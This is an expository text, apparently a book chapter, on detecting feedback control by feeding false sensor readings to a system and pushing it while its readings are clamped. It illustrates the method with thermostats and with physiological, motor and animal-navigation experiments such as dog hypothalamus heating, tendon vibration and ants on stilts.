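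Whichever falsification the experimenter chooses should be small at first, for two reasons drawn from studies of standing balance. *Assessment of balance control mechanisms in patient populations using perturbation-based modeling* notes that participants do not notice sufficiently weak, random-looking disturbances, so these interfere less with normal balance. *Reliability of System Identification Techniques to Assess Standing Balance in Healthy Elderly* reports that one measure of people's sensitivity to a rotation fell from 1.13 to 0.82 as the rotation's amplitude doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 radians. A system may respond proportionally less to a larger disturbance, so an experimenter should try several sizes before generalizing from one.

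A large excursion can also cause another controller to act. In Powers's story, a groundskeeper arrests the experimenter after the strain gauges are disconnected and the statue leans noticeably. Powers suggests that the experimenter may have discovered a second system controlling the statue.

### Predictions, shams and measurements

Before starting, the experimenter should write down which way the physical variable will move, how far, and how soon. If the loop gain is known, the formulas in the previous section give the size of the shift. If it is not, the experimenter can still predict the direction and an upper limit, because a simple controller never moves the variable by more than a steady offset. If the variable moves further, the intervention has probably done something besides adding a constant to the reading.

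The run also has to last long enough. The heated room completes more than 99 per cent of its shift within half an hour. Someone who checked after two minutes would see only a small part of the shift and could mistake the room for a passive system.

A *sham* intervention repeats everything about the falsification except the false reading. For the rubber bands, the experimenter uses the same camera, screen and cover but shows the knot in its true position. For the thermostat, the experimenter can point the same lamp away from the sensor, so that it heats the room equally without warming the sensor directly. Any movement that also occurs in the sham runs comes from the equipment or from the lamp's effect on the room. Runkel's card allows a similar comparison, since hiding the experimenter's hand uses the same card and causes much the same distraction as hiding the knot.

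Randomizing the order of the sham and real runs prevents a slow drift in the weather or in a participant's attention from looking like an effect of the falsification. After each real run, the experimenter should remove the falsification and check that the variable returns to its old resting value.

The experimenter needs to measure the physical variable with something the falsification cannot affect. For the knot, this could be a ruler on the table, and for the room, a second thermometer well away from the lamp. The system's output alone does not show which variable it controls. In a 2009 paper, Marken responds to critics who say that one could learn what a thermostat controls by warming the air near its sensor with a heater and watching the furnace. He argues that a system controlling something else, such as humidity, would show the same relationship. A drop in the furnace's output therefore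 shows only that the system responds to the heater.

The experimenter should also record the falsified reading if possible. A strong controller brings it most of the way back to its old value, whereas the thermometer in the passive shed keeps reading too high while the lamp is on.

### Pushing while the reading is clamped

In the converse test, the experimenter pushes the physical variable while a clamp keeps the reading at its usual value. Suppose the software freezes the knot's image on the dot and the experimenter pulls the other end of the rubber bands by six inches. The controller sees no error, so the knot should move about three inches, just as it does when a peg holds the controller's end. If it moves much less, the controller is getting information from somewhere else, most likely from the tension in the finger.

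Clamping the sensor's reading catches a case that the offset alone would misclassify. Suppose a heater is controlled only by an outdoor thermometer and gives out more heat when the weather is colder. If a lamp warms that thermometer, the heater turns down and the room settles at a lower temperature. The room also recovers after someone briefly warms it, because the extra heat leaks out through the walls. The room therefore resists pushes and follows a false reading, even though the heater is not correcting the room's temperature. Clamping the outdoor reading reveals this, because pushes on the room have the same effect with or without the clamp.

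In the controlled room, by contrast, the clamp multiplies the effect of a steady push by 1 + L, where L is the loop gain. The offset test gives a separate estimate of L. If the room follows nine tenths of an offset, L is 9, and the same push should move the room ten times as far with the clamp as without it. If the two estimates differ greatly, either the simple model does not describe the system or one of the interventions had an unintended effect.

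The clamped value has to be close to the sensor's usual reading, and the system's output should stay steady before the push begins. With an integral controller, even a small mismatch makes the output drift, so the experimenter should keep these runs short and subtract the drift measured in runs without a push.

### Interpreting the results

The table below combines the two main results. A variable resists pushes if it returns afterwards, or moves less under a steady push than it would if nothing opposed the push. It follows false readings if it settles at a new value during the falsification but not during the sham.

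The remaining possibility is a system that follows false readings but doesn't resist pushes. For example, a motorized blind may come down a fixed distance when a roof sensor registers strong sunlight. If someone pulls the blind a little lower by hand, it stays there, but if someone shades the sensor, the blind goes up.

| | Follows false readings | Does not follow false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Resists pushes | Controller, provided that clamping the reading weakens the resistance (heated room with a thermostat) | Passive attractor (marble in a bowl), or a controller that uses a different sensor |
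| Does not resist pushes | One-way response to a stimulus (motorized blind) | Neither (marble on a level table) |

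## False readings in the body's regulation

The Antarctic icefish has a steadier core temperature than large mammals do, because it lives in sea water that stays at one temperature. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* to show that a stable body temperature need not be regulated. A dog's temperature is also steady. To test whether that steadiness depends on a sensor's reading, physiologists have warmed or cooled dogs' temperature sensors while leaving the rest of the body free to change.

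### Heating and cooling the hypothalamus

Many of a mammal's most important temperature sensors are neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Most fire faster as they get warmer (Romanovsky, *Thermoregulation*, 2007). Faster firing sets off defences against heat, such as panting, and slower firing sets off defences against cold, such as shivering. Heating these neurons with a small probe therefore gives a dog a false reading of its body temperature.

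For *Interaction of central and peripheral factors in physiological temperature regulation* (1961), Fusco, Hardy and Hammel heated this region in unanaesthetized dogs in cool, neutral and warm rooms. The dogs' core temperature fell by 0.8 to 1.0 °C in every room. In the neutral room, their resting heat production dropped by 30 to 40 per cent. In the cool room, the heating inhibited their shivering, and in the warm room they panted vigorously and the blood vessels in their skin widened.

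The probe cannot have cooled the dogs directly, because it added heat to them. When the experimenters stopped the heating, the dogs shivered in response to their lowered core temperature, and resuming the heating suppressed the shivering. Core temperature fell by about a degree because the dogs produced less heat in one room and lost more heat in another, so the drop was not the by-product of a reflex in one organ.

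Hammel and colleagues (1963) held the temperature reading fixed by running water through six thin tubes placed around a dog's hypothalamus. They kept the hypothalamus at about 39.0 °C while they measured the dog's responses in neutral and cold surroundings. Raising or lowering the hypothalamic temperature by one degree produced a strong response.

Animals also use behavior to correct a false brain temperature. Evelyn Satinoff found in 1964 that rats pressed a bar to turn on a heat lamp while she cooled their hypothalamus. Eleanor Adair and colleagues later found that squirrel monkeys chose warmer air when their hypothalamus was cooled and cooler air when it was heated.

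Clamping a thermostat's only sensor removes all the feedback, but clamping a dog's hypothalamus removes only some. Romanovsky lists other sensors in the skin, the spinal cord, the oesophagus, the stomach and the large veins of the abdomen. If the hypothalamus is too warm and the dog's body cools, these still detect the cooling and can limit it. The fall in core temperature therefore measures the effect of one reading among several, and would underestimate the strength of the whole system.

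The effect of a false reading can also disappear when an effector has no range left. In *The Interaction of Skin and Hypothalamic Temperatures as Thermoregulatory Drives*, a thesis on unanaesthetized cats, William Hunter reports that heating the hypothalamus did little to widen blood vessels when warm skin had already opened them almost fully. Hunter concludes that skin and hypothalamic temperature are both inputs, and the influence of each depends on the other and on the surroundings.

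A companion review to the icefish paper (Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which heating a ram's scrotum lowered the ram's core temperature by several degrees. Heating an equal area of skin on the trunk did not. The trunk heating works like a sham, since it warms the ram about as much but acts on different sensors. According to the review, it is still unknown why the ram's other sensors fail to correct such a large fall.

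### An adjustable set point or a combined reading

Hammel and colleagues also measured hypothalamic temperature in dogs without heating or cooling the hypothalamus, and the results did not fit a simple thermostat. A resting dog in a cold room shivered although its hypothalamus was at least as warm as in a neutral room. In a hot room, it panted although its hypothalamus was no warmer than usual. During sleep, the hypothalamus was 1 to 2 °C cooler than when the dog was awake, yet the dog's responses were the same.

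Hammel's explanation was that the hypothalamus compares its temperature with a *set point*, the physiologists' term for a reference value, which warmer skin lowers and colder skin raises. Hammel (1965), in *Neurones and Temperature Regulation*, wrote cautiously that each response behaved "as if" its size were proportional to the deviation from a set point, and as if the set point fell at the start of sleep or exercise and rose in fever.

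A little algebra shows why the "as if" matters. Suppose the strength of a dog's panting, P, is proportional to the difference between its hypothalamic temperature, T_h, and a set point, S:

P = k(T_h − S)

Suppose also that S falls by c degrees for every degree that the skin temperature, T_s, rises, so that S = S₀ − c·T_s. Substituting this into the first equation gives

P = k(T_h + c·T_s − S₀)

The same equation also describes a dog with a fixed set point, S₀, instead of a moving one, and a reading that combines brain and skin temperatures. Mitchell and colleagues prefer this description, in which the body regulates an integrated temperature. They sometimes simplify that temperature to w·T_core + (1 − w)·T_skin, where w is the weight given to the core. Measurements of skin temperature, brain temperature and panting could not distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same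 panting in every case.

Fever raises the same difficulty. Crawshaw and Stitt (1975) injected 20 to 500 nanograms of prostaglandin E1 into the front of squirrel monkeys' hypothalamus (*Behavioural and autonomic induction of prostaglandin E-1 fever in squirrel monkeys*). Larger doses raised the monkeys' temperature more. In cool surroundings the rise came entirely from extra heat production. Near the warm end of the monkeys' comfortable range, narrowed blood vessels also contributed. A substance that made the warm-sensing neurons fire more slowly would have the same effect as a raised set point, which is how textbooks describe fever. Similarly, a heated room gets warmer whether its thermostat reads too low or someone turns up the dial.

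### Regulation without a central comparator

Romanovsky rejects the central comparator. In his account, shivering, sweating and the other responses each have a separate loop, with its own sensors and nerves to the muscles, glands or vessels. Each loop switches on at a particular combination of core and skin temperatures. Nothing in the brain computes an overall body temperature or compares it with a set point. The loops stay coordinated because they all affect, and respond to, the temperature of the same body.

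He builds on work by Kobayashi, who argued that each temperature-sensing neuron starts to fire at its own threshold and its connections carry the signal to an effector, without another part of the brain evaluating the temperature. If enough of these neurons fire, the animal shivers or pants.

Suppose a room has a heater that switches on below 19 °C and a fan that switches on above 23 °C. No wire connects them, and neither contains a target temperature for the room. Yet the room stays near 19 °C on cold days and near 23 °C on hot ones if both devices are powerful enough.

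If lamps keep the heater's and cooler's switches two degrees warmer than the room, the room settles near 17 °C on cold days and near 21 °C on hot days. The false readings change the temperature at which the room settles, even though no comparator or set point serves the room as a whole. The shift would look much the same if a single thermostat ran both devices.

Warming only the heater's switch would change the room's temperature on cold days but not on hot days, which would suggest that the two devices use separate readings. On a mild day, with the room at 20 °C and both devices off, the two lamps would change nothing. An experimenter who tested only on mild days could conclude that the room had no controller.

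McAllen, Tanaka and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple thermoregulatory effectors with independent central controls*, offer an evolutionary reason to expect separate loops. Heat-saving and heat-producing mechanisms would have evolved one at a time, each on top of the existing ones, and the resulting loops may not need nerves to coordinate them. The group also recorded nerve signals to four targets in anaesthetized rats: the blood vessels of the tail, the vessels of the hairy skin, heat-producing brown fat, and the fibres that adjust the tension sensors in the hind-leg muscles.

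Cooling the skin activated all four signals, but at very different temperatures. Relative to skin temperature, core temperature had the most influence on the tail vessels and the least on the muscle fibres. The effectors could all use one integrated temperature and still have different thresholds. But a single integrated temperature combines core and skin temperature in only one proportion, so the differences in their relative influence are harder to explain. The rats were under anaesthetic, so the differences may be smaller or larger in an alert animal.

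Mitchell and colleagues agree that there is no single set point, but keep the term for the thresholds of individual effectors. They also warn against expecting the body to return to a threshold, and find no evidence that any animal regulates its temperature by integral control. An animal that pants in hot surroundings settles somewhat above its panting threshold, just as the proportionally heated room settled below its dial setting. Romanovsky calls this resting temperature the *balance point*.

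### Blood calcium

The parathyroid glands, in the neck, release a hormone that raises blood calcium. Receptors on the gland cells sense blood calcium and suppress the hormone as calcium rises. A drug or a mutation that changes these receptors can falsify the reading for months or for life, longer than a probe in a dog's brain could.

Cinacalcet is a calcimimetic, a drug that makes the calcium-sensing receptor more sensitive (*Clinical and biochemical outcomes of cinacalcet treatment of familial hypocalciuric hypercalcemia*). The parathyroid glands then respond as if the blood contained more calcium than it does. They release less hormone, and the actual calcium level falls.

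Inactivating mutations in the receptor's gene do the reverse. People who inherit one defective copy have *familial hypocalciuric hypercalcaemia*, a usually harmless condition in which blood calcium is high throughout life and urine calcium is low. *The Molecular Basis of Calcium and Phosphorus Inherited Metabolic Disorders* also describes the opposite condition, in which an activating mutation makes the receptor too sensitive and blood calcium is low. A side effect of cinacalcet could not explain why mutations in the same receptor move calcium in both directions, though it might explain the fall in calcium seen with the drug.

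*Identification and characterization of a novel CASR mutation causing familial hypocalciuric hypercalcemia* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old man with a mutation in the calcium-sensing receptor. His total calcium was 12.5 milligrams per decilitre, while most laboratories put the upper limit of normal at about 10.5. His parathyroid hormone was also too high for that level of calcium, as one would expect if his glands were registering less calcium than his blood contained. His calcium fell to 10.1 on cinacalcet, which partly or wholly cancelled the sensor error caused by the mutation.

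Surgery provides some evidence that the body defends a raised calcium level. *Familial Hyperparathyroidism* reports that patients with this condition almost always still have high calcium after surgeons remove part or even most of their parathyroid tissue. If the remaining tissue had kept releasing hormone at its old rate, calcium should have fallen. It probably released more because its insensitive receptors registered too little calcium.

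This is indirect evidence, because the surgeon disturbs the glands and not the calcium itself. These patients' kidneys also retain more calcium than usual, and neck surgery does not change that. Infusing calcium, or binding some of the calcium in the blood, and then watching whether the level recovers would test the defence more directly. The man's response to cinacalcet shows that a change in the reading moved his calcium, but not whether his body would have defended the new level of 10.1 against a disturbance.

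### Blood glucose

The evidence of defence is better for glucose. The beta cells of the pancreas release insulin, which lowers blood glucose. They sense glucose using an enzyme called *glucokinase*, which carries out the first step in breaking glucose down inside the cell. When glucose rises, this step speeds up and the cell releases more insulin. *Update on clinical screening of maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY)* describes an inherited defect in glucokinase as a disturbance of glucose sensing. A beta cell with less working glucokinase needs more glucose in the blood to release the same amount of insulin.

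In *Use of HbA1c in the Identification of Patients with Hyperglycaemia*, people with a glucokinase mutation had an average fasting glucose of 6.9 millimoles per litre, compared with 5.0 in relatives without one. The percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, a longer-term measure, averaged 6.6 in people with the mutation and 5.6 in their relatives. If glucose control were perfect, a sensor that read about 28% too low would produce the same change in fasting glucose, since 5.0/6.9 is about 0.72. *Monogenic Defects of Beta Cell Function* reports that mutations that make glucokinase overactive have the opposite effect, causing too much insulin and low blood glucose.

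Disturbances in both directions have little lasting effect on the raised level. In patients with an inactivating mutation, blood glucose has usually risen by less than 3.0 millimoles per litre two hours after they drink 75 grams of glucose, according to *Pregnancy in Women With Monogenic Diabetes due to Pathogenic Variants*. The review also describes glucose-lowering treatment as ineffective outside pregnancy, although between 20 and 50 per cent of patients in the studies it covers had received insulin or glucose-lowering tablets before doctors found the mutation. A pancreas that registers normal glucose as too low would be expected to cut its own insulin when a doctor adds some.

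The liver also uses glucokinase, so the mutation may change how the liver handles glucose as well as how the pancreas senses it. A change in the liver would be a disturbance, not a false reading. But beta cells with accurate sensors would respond to the extra glucose by releasing more insulin, which would remove much of the rise. Glucose stays high for life with so little correction, which suggests that the beta cells sense the level wrongly.

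Patients also vary a good deal around the averages. *Phenotype Heterogeneity in Glucokinase–Maturity-Onset Diabetes of the Young (GCK-MODY) Patients* found that 32 per cent of its patients met the criteria for diabetes, compared with about half in earlier reports. It also found that the type of mutation did not reliably predict a patient's response to a glucose drink.

Beta cells release more insulin as glucose rises, and glucose settles where the insulin released is just enough to balance the supply. These mutations make the enzyme less active, which shifts the whole curve of insulin output towards higher glucose, so glucose settles at a higher level. Medical writers say that the mutations raise the set point for insulin release, although the beta cells need not store the number 5.0 anywhere.

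### Body weight as a disputed case

Many adults keep roughly the same weight for years and regain what they lose on a diet. On the *set-point model*, this happens because the brain senses how much fat the body holds and adjusts eating and energy use to keep that amount near a set level. *Sex matters*, a review of fat tissue and metabolism, calls such a system a *lipostat*, in which the brain senses the size of the fat stores through a signal from the fat.

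In *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) favour the *settling-point model*, in which the body does little to regulate its weight towards a fixed value. Weight settles at a level determined by a person's genes, food and surroundings, which would explain why so many people have become heavier as their surroundings changed.

Body weight could settle without a sensor. Suppose a person burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram of body weight and always eats 2,100. At 70 kilograms, intake and expenditure match. If they diet down to 65 kilograms and then return to 2,100 a day, they eat more than they burn and drift back to 70. If they start eating 2,400, they drift up to 80. Their weight behaves like the water in the bathtub with an open drain, because a bigger body loses energy faster. Regaining weight after a diet is therefore weak evidence for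 a set point.

The *dual intervention point model*, associated with the biologist John Speakman, combines the other two. Weight drifts freely between a lower and an upper limit, and the body corrects it only near the limits, much as the heater and fan stay off on a mild day. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* finds no consensus on which of the three models is correct.

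#### Leptin

Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and the brain responds to it. A few people and some laboratory animals have a genetic defect that prevents them from making working leptin, so their brains receive the signal of a body without fat, however much fat they carry. The introduction to *Increased weight loading reduces body weight and body fat in obese subjects* recounts that they become severely obese and that leptin treatment reverses the obesity in both animals and humans.

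This nearly clamps the reading, first at zero and then at a higher value set by the dose. It shows that body fat depends on the leptin signal, which the bathtub model leaves out. It is weaker evidence about ordinary weight, because clamping a signal at zero moves it far outside its usual range.

Most obese people already have high leptin levels, and extra leptin has only a limited effect on them. But blocking leptin in mice that had become obese on a rich diet increased their fat as much as it did in lean mice, so the obese mice were still responding to leptin. A low leptin signal seems to change eating much more than a high one. This fits a lower limit on fat better than a single set point with equal corrections in both directions.

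#### The gravitostat

Jansson and colleagues proposed that the body also senses its weight through the load on its bones, and called this system the *gravitostat*. *Obesity and Bone* describes an experiment in which they implanted fluid-filled capsules weighing about 15 per cent of body weight in the abdomens of rats and mice that had become obese on a rich diet. Control animals received empty capsules weighing 3 per cent.

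The animals with heavy capsules were already losing weight relative to the controls on the second day. By day 14, the loss had offset 80 per cent of the added load. They lost mainly white fat, because they ate less. When the researchers gave other animals only as much food as the loaded ones ate, those animals lost as much weight. Mice that could not make leptin also responded to the capsules.

Whether the capsule counts as a push or a false reading depends on the candidate variable, as with the loudspeaker near the beaver's dam. The capsule pushes the total load on the legs, which the animals brought most of the way back. It also falsifies a reading of the animals' own weight, which was unchanged when the capsule went in and fell afterwards. If the 80 per cent were the final value, it would correspond to a loop gain of 4 in the proportional model.

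The empty capsules controlled for the surgery and for the space a capsule takes up, but a heavy capsule might still hurt more after an operation. In *Increased weight-bearing load reduces biological body weight* (2025), the researchers therefore implanted the capsules first and filled them two weeks later. The added load still reduced food intake and weight gain, without changing the animals' sodium or water balance.

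Researchers have also run experiments to find the sensor. *The effect of increased weight loading on body weight* (2026) reports that loading had less effect in mice whose bone-forming cells lacked Piezo1, a channel that responds to mechanical force. Interfering with TrkA, a receptor involved in nerve signalling, also weakened the effect. These experiments resemble Powers's step of disconnecting the statue's strain gauges. Some of the effect remained, so other sensors may contribute, or part of the weight loss may have a different cause.

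The same group reports that people who wore weighted vests lost fat but not lean mass. The human evidence is harder to interpret because walking in a heavy vest takes extra energy, so the vest may reduce body fat directly as well as falsify the body's reading of its weight.

Researchers have also tested the gravitostat by keeping animals in a centrifuge, which increases the load on their whole body. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, a review by proponents of the gravitostat, says that a large majority of these studies, but not all, found a loss of weight. The proponents suggest that leptin mainly protects against having too little fat and the gravitostat against having too much.

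If load sensing worked equally in both directions, taking weight off an animal's legs should make it eat more. *A new type of simulated partial gravity apparatus for rats* describes pulleys and springs that supported part of the load on rats' hind legs. The rats ate about as much as the controls and lost a little weight for a few days before their weight levelled off. The researchers built the apparatus to study bone, and a harness may affect a rat in other ways. The result also fits a gravitostat that acts only above an upper limit, since a rat below that limit would not respond to a lighter load.

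## False readings in movement and navigation

An arm settles in about a second, whereas body weight takes weeks, so experimenters can push the arm or falsify its sensors many times in one session. An early experiment on monkeys seemed to show that an arm can reach its target without any sensor.

### Pointing without feeling the arm

Polit and Bizzi trained three rhesus monkeys to point at a target with the hand and forearm and hold that position for about a second to earn a reward. The monkeys could not see the arm. On some trials, the experimenters unexpectedly moved the forearm before the monkey began to point, but it still arrived accurately at the target. They then *deafferented* the arms (cut the sensory nerves) and displaced the forearm again, and it still reached the target.

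Cutting the nerves serves the same purpose as the blindfold in Powers's test. The arm still recovered after the brain had lost all sensation from it, so the recovery cannot have depended on a reading of the arm's position.

Port (2001), in *Mass-Spring System and the Pollit-Bizzi Experiment*, explains the result by comparing the arm to a toy spring hanging from a hand. However far someone pulls the spring, it settles at the height where its tension balances its weight. The elbow has two opposing sets of springy muscles, the flexors that bend it and the extensors that straighten it, and the brain can make either set stiffer by activating it more. Let θ be the angle by which the elbow is bent, with zero for a straight arm. If the flexors alone would bring the elbow to θ_f and the extensors alone to θ_e, their pulls cancel at

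θ* = (k_f·θ_f + k_e·θ_e) / (k_f + k_e)

where k_f and k_e are the two stiffnesses. Suppose θ_f is 120° and θ_e is zero. With equal stiffnesses the elbow rests at 60°, and with flexors twice as stiff as the extensors it rests at 80°.

Once the brain has set the muscle stiffnesses, the elbow returns to 80° from any starting angle, although nothing measures the angle. The final posture is therefore a passive attractor, even though the muscles use energy to maintain it. The monkey sets this attractor before each trial and does not correct the arm's movement afterwards.

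Later experiments complicated this account. In its simplest version, the brain switches to the new stiffnesses at once and the arm swings to its new balance point. Bizzi, Accornero and colleagues (1984), in *Posture control and trajectory formation during arm movement*, point out that the course of the movement should then depend only on how fast the muscles contract and on the arm's mechanics. They tested this by holding the forearms of intact and deafferented monkeys. Recordings of moderately fast movements indicate that the balance point shifts gradually, so the brain seems to guide the arm during the movement as well as set its destination.

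People who have lost the sense of their limbs' position do worse than the monkeys did. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes a man known as IW who moved his wrist to targets without seeing his hand. Under the mass-spring account, he would set a final position, so an error in where he started would not affect where he ended. If he instead reproduced a movement of a certain size, the whole starting error would remain at the end. On average, 75 per cent of it remained, compared with 32.5 per cent in people with normal sensation. At a few positions, including the middle of the wrist's range, his final positions were more consistent and looked more like position control, but they were still inaccurate on average.

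The monkeys had practised their task, which may have taught them the right stiffnesses for their targets. IW's results suggest that a deafferented person can move this way for some postures but usually does not. According to *The complementary dominance hypothesis*, another deafferented person, GL, reached along notably different paths from people her age when she could not see her arm.

Albert, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2020), in *Postural control of arm and fingers through integration of movement commands*, found that the commands that hold an arm in place depend on the mathematical integral of the commands that moved it there. If the movement command varies from trial to trial, the holding command varies with it, which is further evidence that the brain does not choose the holding command from the target alone.

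### Vibrating a tendon

Muscles contain length sensors, called muscle spindles, that fire more as the muscle stretches. A vibrator pressed against the tendon also makes them fire, which gives the brain a false reading of the muscle's length. In *Proprioceptive illusions induced by muscle vibration* (1972), Goodwin, McCloskey and Matthews vibrated the tendon of the biceps or triceps 100 times a second, and participants misjudged the angle of the elbow by as much as 40 degrees. The elbow felt as if the vibrated muscle had been stretched, so vibrating the biceps made the arm feel straighter than it was.

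In *The Effects of Muscle Vibration on the Attainment of Intended Final Position*, Capaday and Cooke (1981) tested whether the false reading also changes where a movement ends. Fifteen people held a pivoting handle and swung the forearm through 65 degrees between two targets each time they heard a sound. They normally reached both targets as well with their eyes closed as with them open.

Vibrating the biceps made participants stop 15 to 20 degrees short when they straightened the arm, and vibrating the triceps made them stop short when they bent it. A controller should produce these shifts, because an arm that feels straighter than it is seems to reach its target early. The error appeared in every participant, including Cooke, who understood the effect and was trying to compensate for it.

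Vibrating the muscle doing the pulling had no effect. This makes a good sham, because the participant felt the same buzzing from the same 70-gram device on the same arm. To explain the difference, Capaday and Cooke note that spindles go quiet in a muscle that is actively shortening, and suggest that the brain monitors the lengthening muscle.

The vibration might also have made the stretched muscle contract by reflex, which would hold the arm back even if the brain ignored the false reading. But this reflex also responds to a signal of muscle length, so the shift would still be an effect of a false reading, only through a different loop.

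People in further experiments corrected errors that did not exist. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, a channel confined the participant's hand to a straight path. Vibration made participants push sideways against the channel's wall, apparently to undo a change in the hand's position that they had only felt. Standing people react similarly. *Sensory Integration during Vibration of Postural Muscle Tendons* explains that vibrating the Achilles tendons of someone with closed eyes produces the signals of a forward sway, and the person leans backwards. Vibrating the tendons at the front of the shins makes the person lean forwards.

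Vibrating a muscle produces a less steady error than placing a lamp beside a thermostat. *Proprioceptive Movement Illusions Due to Prolonged Stimulation* reports that under continuous vibration the feeling of movement comes in waves, sometimes reverses, and is followed by a feeling of movement in the opposite direction when the vibration stops. An experimenter who wants a nearly constant offset therefore has to keep the runs short and allow time between them.

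### Springs and sensing in the same limb

The monkeys' arms reached the target without sensation, while Capaday and Cooke's participants missed it because of a false sensation. Both results can come from an arm that uses springs and sensing together. Suppose the springs pull towards the target angle T with stiffness K, and feedback pulls towards T with strength G but acts on a reading that is wrong by b. By the same calculation as for the heated room, the arm rests at

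θ* = T − b·G/(K + G)

With accurate sensors, b is zero and the arm rests at the target. Cutting the nerves makes G zero, but the arm still rests at the target because the springs also pull it there. Vibration makes b nonzero, which shifts the resting angle by a fraction of the error.

This also explains why vibration no longer made Capaday and Cooke's participants miss when they could see a display of the handle's position and the target. Sight adds a third pull towards the target, based on a sensor that the vibrator does not affect. The first few movements with vision often still fell short before a small correction completed them, as one would expect if the visual loop acts later than the others.

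An experimenter could estimate the share due to sensing, G/(K + G), by measuring the illusion and the undershoot in the same people and dividing the undershoot by the illusion. For example, an illusion of 40 degrees and an undershoot of 15 to 20 degrees would give a share between 38 and 50 per cent. These numbers come from different tasks, though, and 40 degrees was the largest error Goodwin and colleagues saw, so the result only illustrates the calculation.

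Another way is to compare how far a steady force moves the arm before and after deafferentation. If it moves the arm three degrees before and five degrees after, the springs supply three fifths of the total stiffness and sensing supplies the rest. This works only if the springs keep the same stiffness, which is doubtful if the animal learns to tense its muscles after losing sensation.

After experimenters cut the nerves from a flesh fly's neck sensors and rolled its head to one side, the head still returned about 40 per cent of the way. In flies anaesthetised with nitrogen, the head also returned 40 per cent of the way immediately. The neck's elasticity therefore seems to account for that part of the correction, and the rest needs working nerves.

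Removing all sensory pathways at once can hide how much each one contributes. In *Coordinated alpha and gamma control of muscles and spindles in movement*, a simulated elbow normally came to rest at about 29.7 degrees. Removing one spindle pathway raised the angle to 33.2 degrees, and removing another lowered it to 27.5. Removing all the pathways raised it only to 31.0 degrees, because the two effects partly cancelled. An experimenter who saw only the last result could conclude that sensing hardly affects the elbow's final position.

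### Ants on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders over more than 100 metres of bare ground in search of food, then runs home in a straight line. It does this by *path integration*, keeping a running record of its directions and distances. It takes its direction from the sky. Biologists were less sure how it measures distance. It can measure distance well in darkness and while carrying loads, so visual motion and energy use seemed unlikely gauges.

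To test whether the ants measure distance by their strides, biologists in Tunisia trained them to walk 10 metres along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder and changed the length of their legs. They fitted some with pig-bristle stilts, cut the feet off others, and cut the legs of others at mid-shin. They then released each ant, holding a piece of food, in a longer parallel channel that had no nest.

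An ant runs steadily until it has covered the distance home, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, searching for the entrance. The biologists recorded the centre of this search. They tested the ants again after the ants had returned to the nest and walked to the feeder on their altered legs. The table gives the median distance from the release point in metres, with 25 ants in each group.

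| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Already altered on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 | 10.55 |
| Normal | 10.20 | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 | 9.55 |
| Cut at mid-shin | 5.75 | 10.25 |

Changing the length of an ant's legs at the feeder works like the scaling error in Powers's program. An ant on stilts travels farther per stride, so it has passed the nest by the time its record of the return matches the outward journey. If it walks both ways on stilts, the outward record contains the same error and the two errors cancel. The second test is therefore a good sham control, because it shows that the stilts did not cause the overshoot by exciting or injuring the ants. The ants also did not have to adapt to a lasting mismatch, as people do when they wear prisms.

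The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. High-speed film of other ants showed average strides of 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps cut at the shin. Scaling the distance by stride length would put the search at about 11.6 metres for stilts and 6.7 for stumps, so the stumps nearly fit but the stilts do not. The biologists first corrected the prediction for walking speed, because faster ants take longer strides, and got 14.25 metres. But the correction assumed a speed of 0.48 metres per second, while the stilted ants in the test averaged 0.29. A follow-up that compared ants at the same stride frequency reported quantitative agreement. The direction of the errors and the second test are stronger evidence for stride measurement than the exact distances.

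The same experiment shows why the choice of push matters. The biologists carried every ant to a different channel, and the ants still ran the distance from the feeder to the nest. An ant accounts for detours it walks, but its stride record contains nothing about being carried. An experimenter who picked up ants and watched for a correction would wrongly conclude that they do not control their distance from home.

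### Turtles in a distant magnetic field

Newly hatched loggerhead turtles from eastern Florida swim out into the North Atlantic and gradually circle it before they return to the American coast. They can detect the strength of the Earth's magnetic field and the angle at which it meets the surface. Both vary from place to place, so together they provide information about the turtle's position.

In *Regional magnetic fields as navigational markers for sea turtles*, Lohmann and colleagues exposed hatchlings to artificial copies of the magnetic fields in three widely separated parts of the ocean. In each field, the hatchlings swam in a direction that would have helped them stay in the circling currents had they been in that part of the ocean. In *Navigating the Atlantic Ocean with Geomagnetic Markers*, Lohmann, Putman and Lohmann report such responses to at least eight fields. Hatchlings showed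 no clear direction in a field from north of the currents, which suggests that they do not have a suitable heading for every location.

The hatchlings had never made the migration, so they cannot have learned the headings from it. *Regional Magnetic Fields as Navigational Markers*, the laboratory's summary, concludes that hatchlings leave the nest ready to respond to particular fields.

In the laboratory, the artificial field clamps the turtle's sensed position, because the field stays the same however long the turtle swims. In open water, swimming would take the turtle to a place with a different field, which could then change its heading. The experiment therefore shows that the reading changes the turtle's heading, but it cannot show where the turtle would settle or whether it would compensate for a current that pushed it off course.

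The turtle could produce these headings by comparing its position with a route and correcting the difference, or each field could trigger a fixed heading, as strong sunlight triggers the motorized blind. Even fixed headings could keep a turtle on its route, because a turtle that drifted into another region would meet another field and turn. To test whether this loop corrects displacements, an experimenter could make the artificial field change as the turtle swims, add a simulated current, and track the turtle's simulated position.

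### A fly with its head upside down

Reversing a reading should make a strong controller run away. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) demonstrated this in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* with an *Eristalis* hoverfly walking inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When they rotated the cylinder, the fly turned with it, keeping its view nearly still. When they twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees, the fly turned continuously.

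The twist puts the head upside down, which reverses left and right in the fly's view. Normally, if the fly drifts left, the stripes appear to move right, and the fly turns right to follow them. When its head is upside down, the same drift makes the stripes appear to move left, so the fly turns further left, which makes them appear to move even faster. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, describe the circling as what one would expect from a loop with inverted feedback.

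Twisting the fly's head also strains its neck, which has its own sensors. Watching the same fly in the dark would be a useful sham test, because a reversed view cannot cause circling when the fly can't see.

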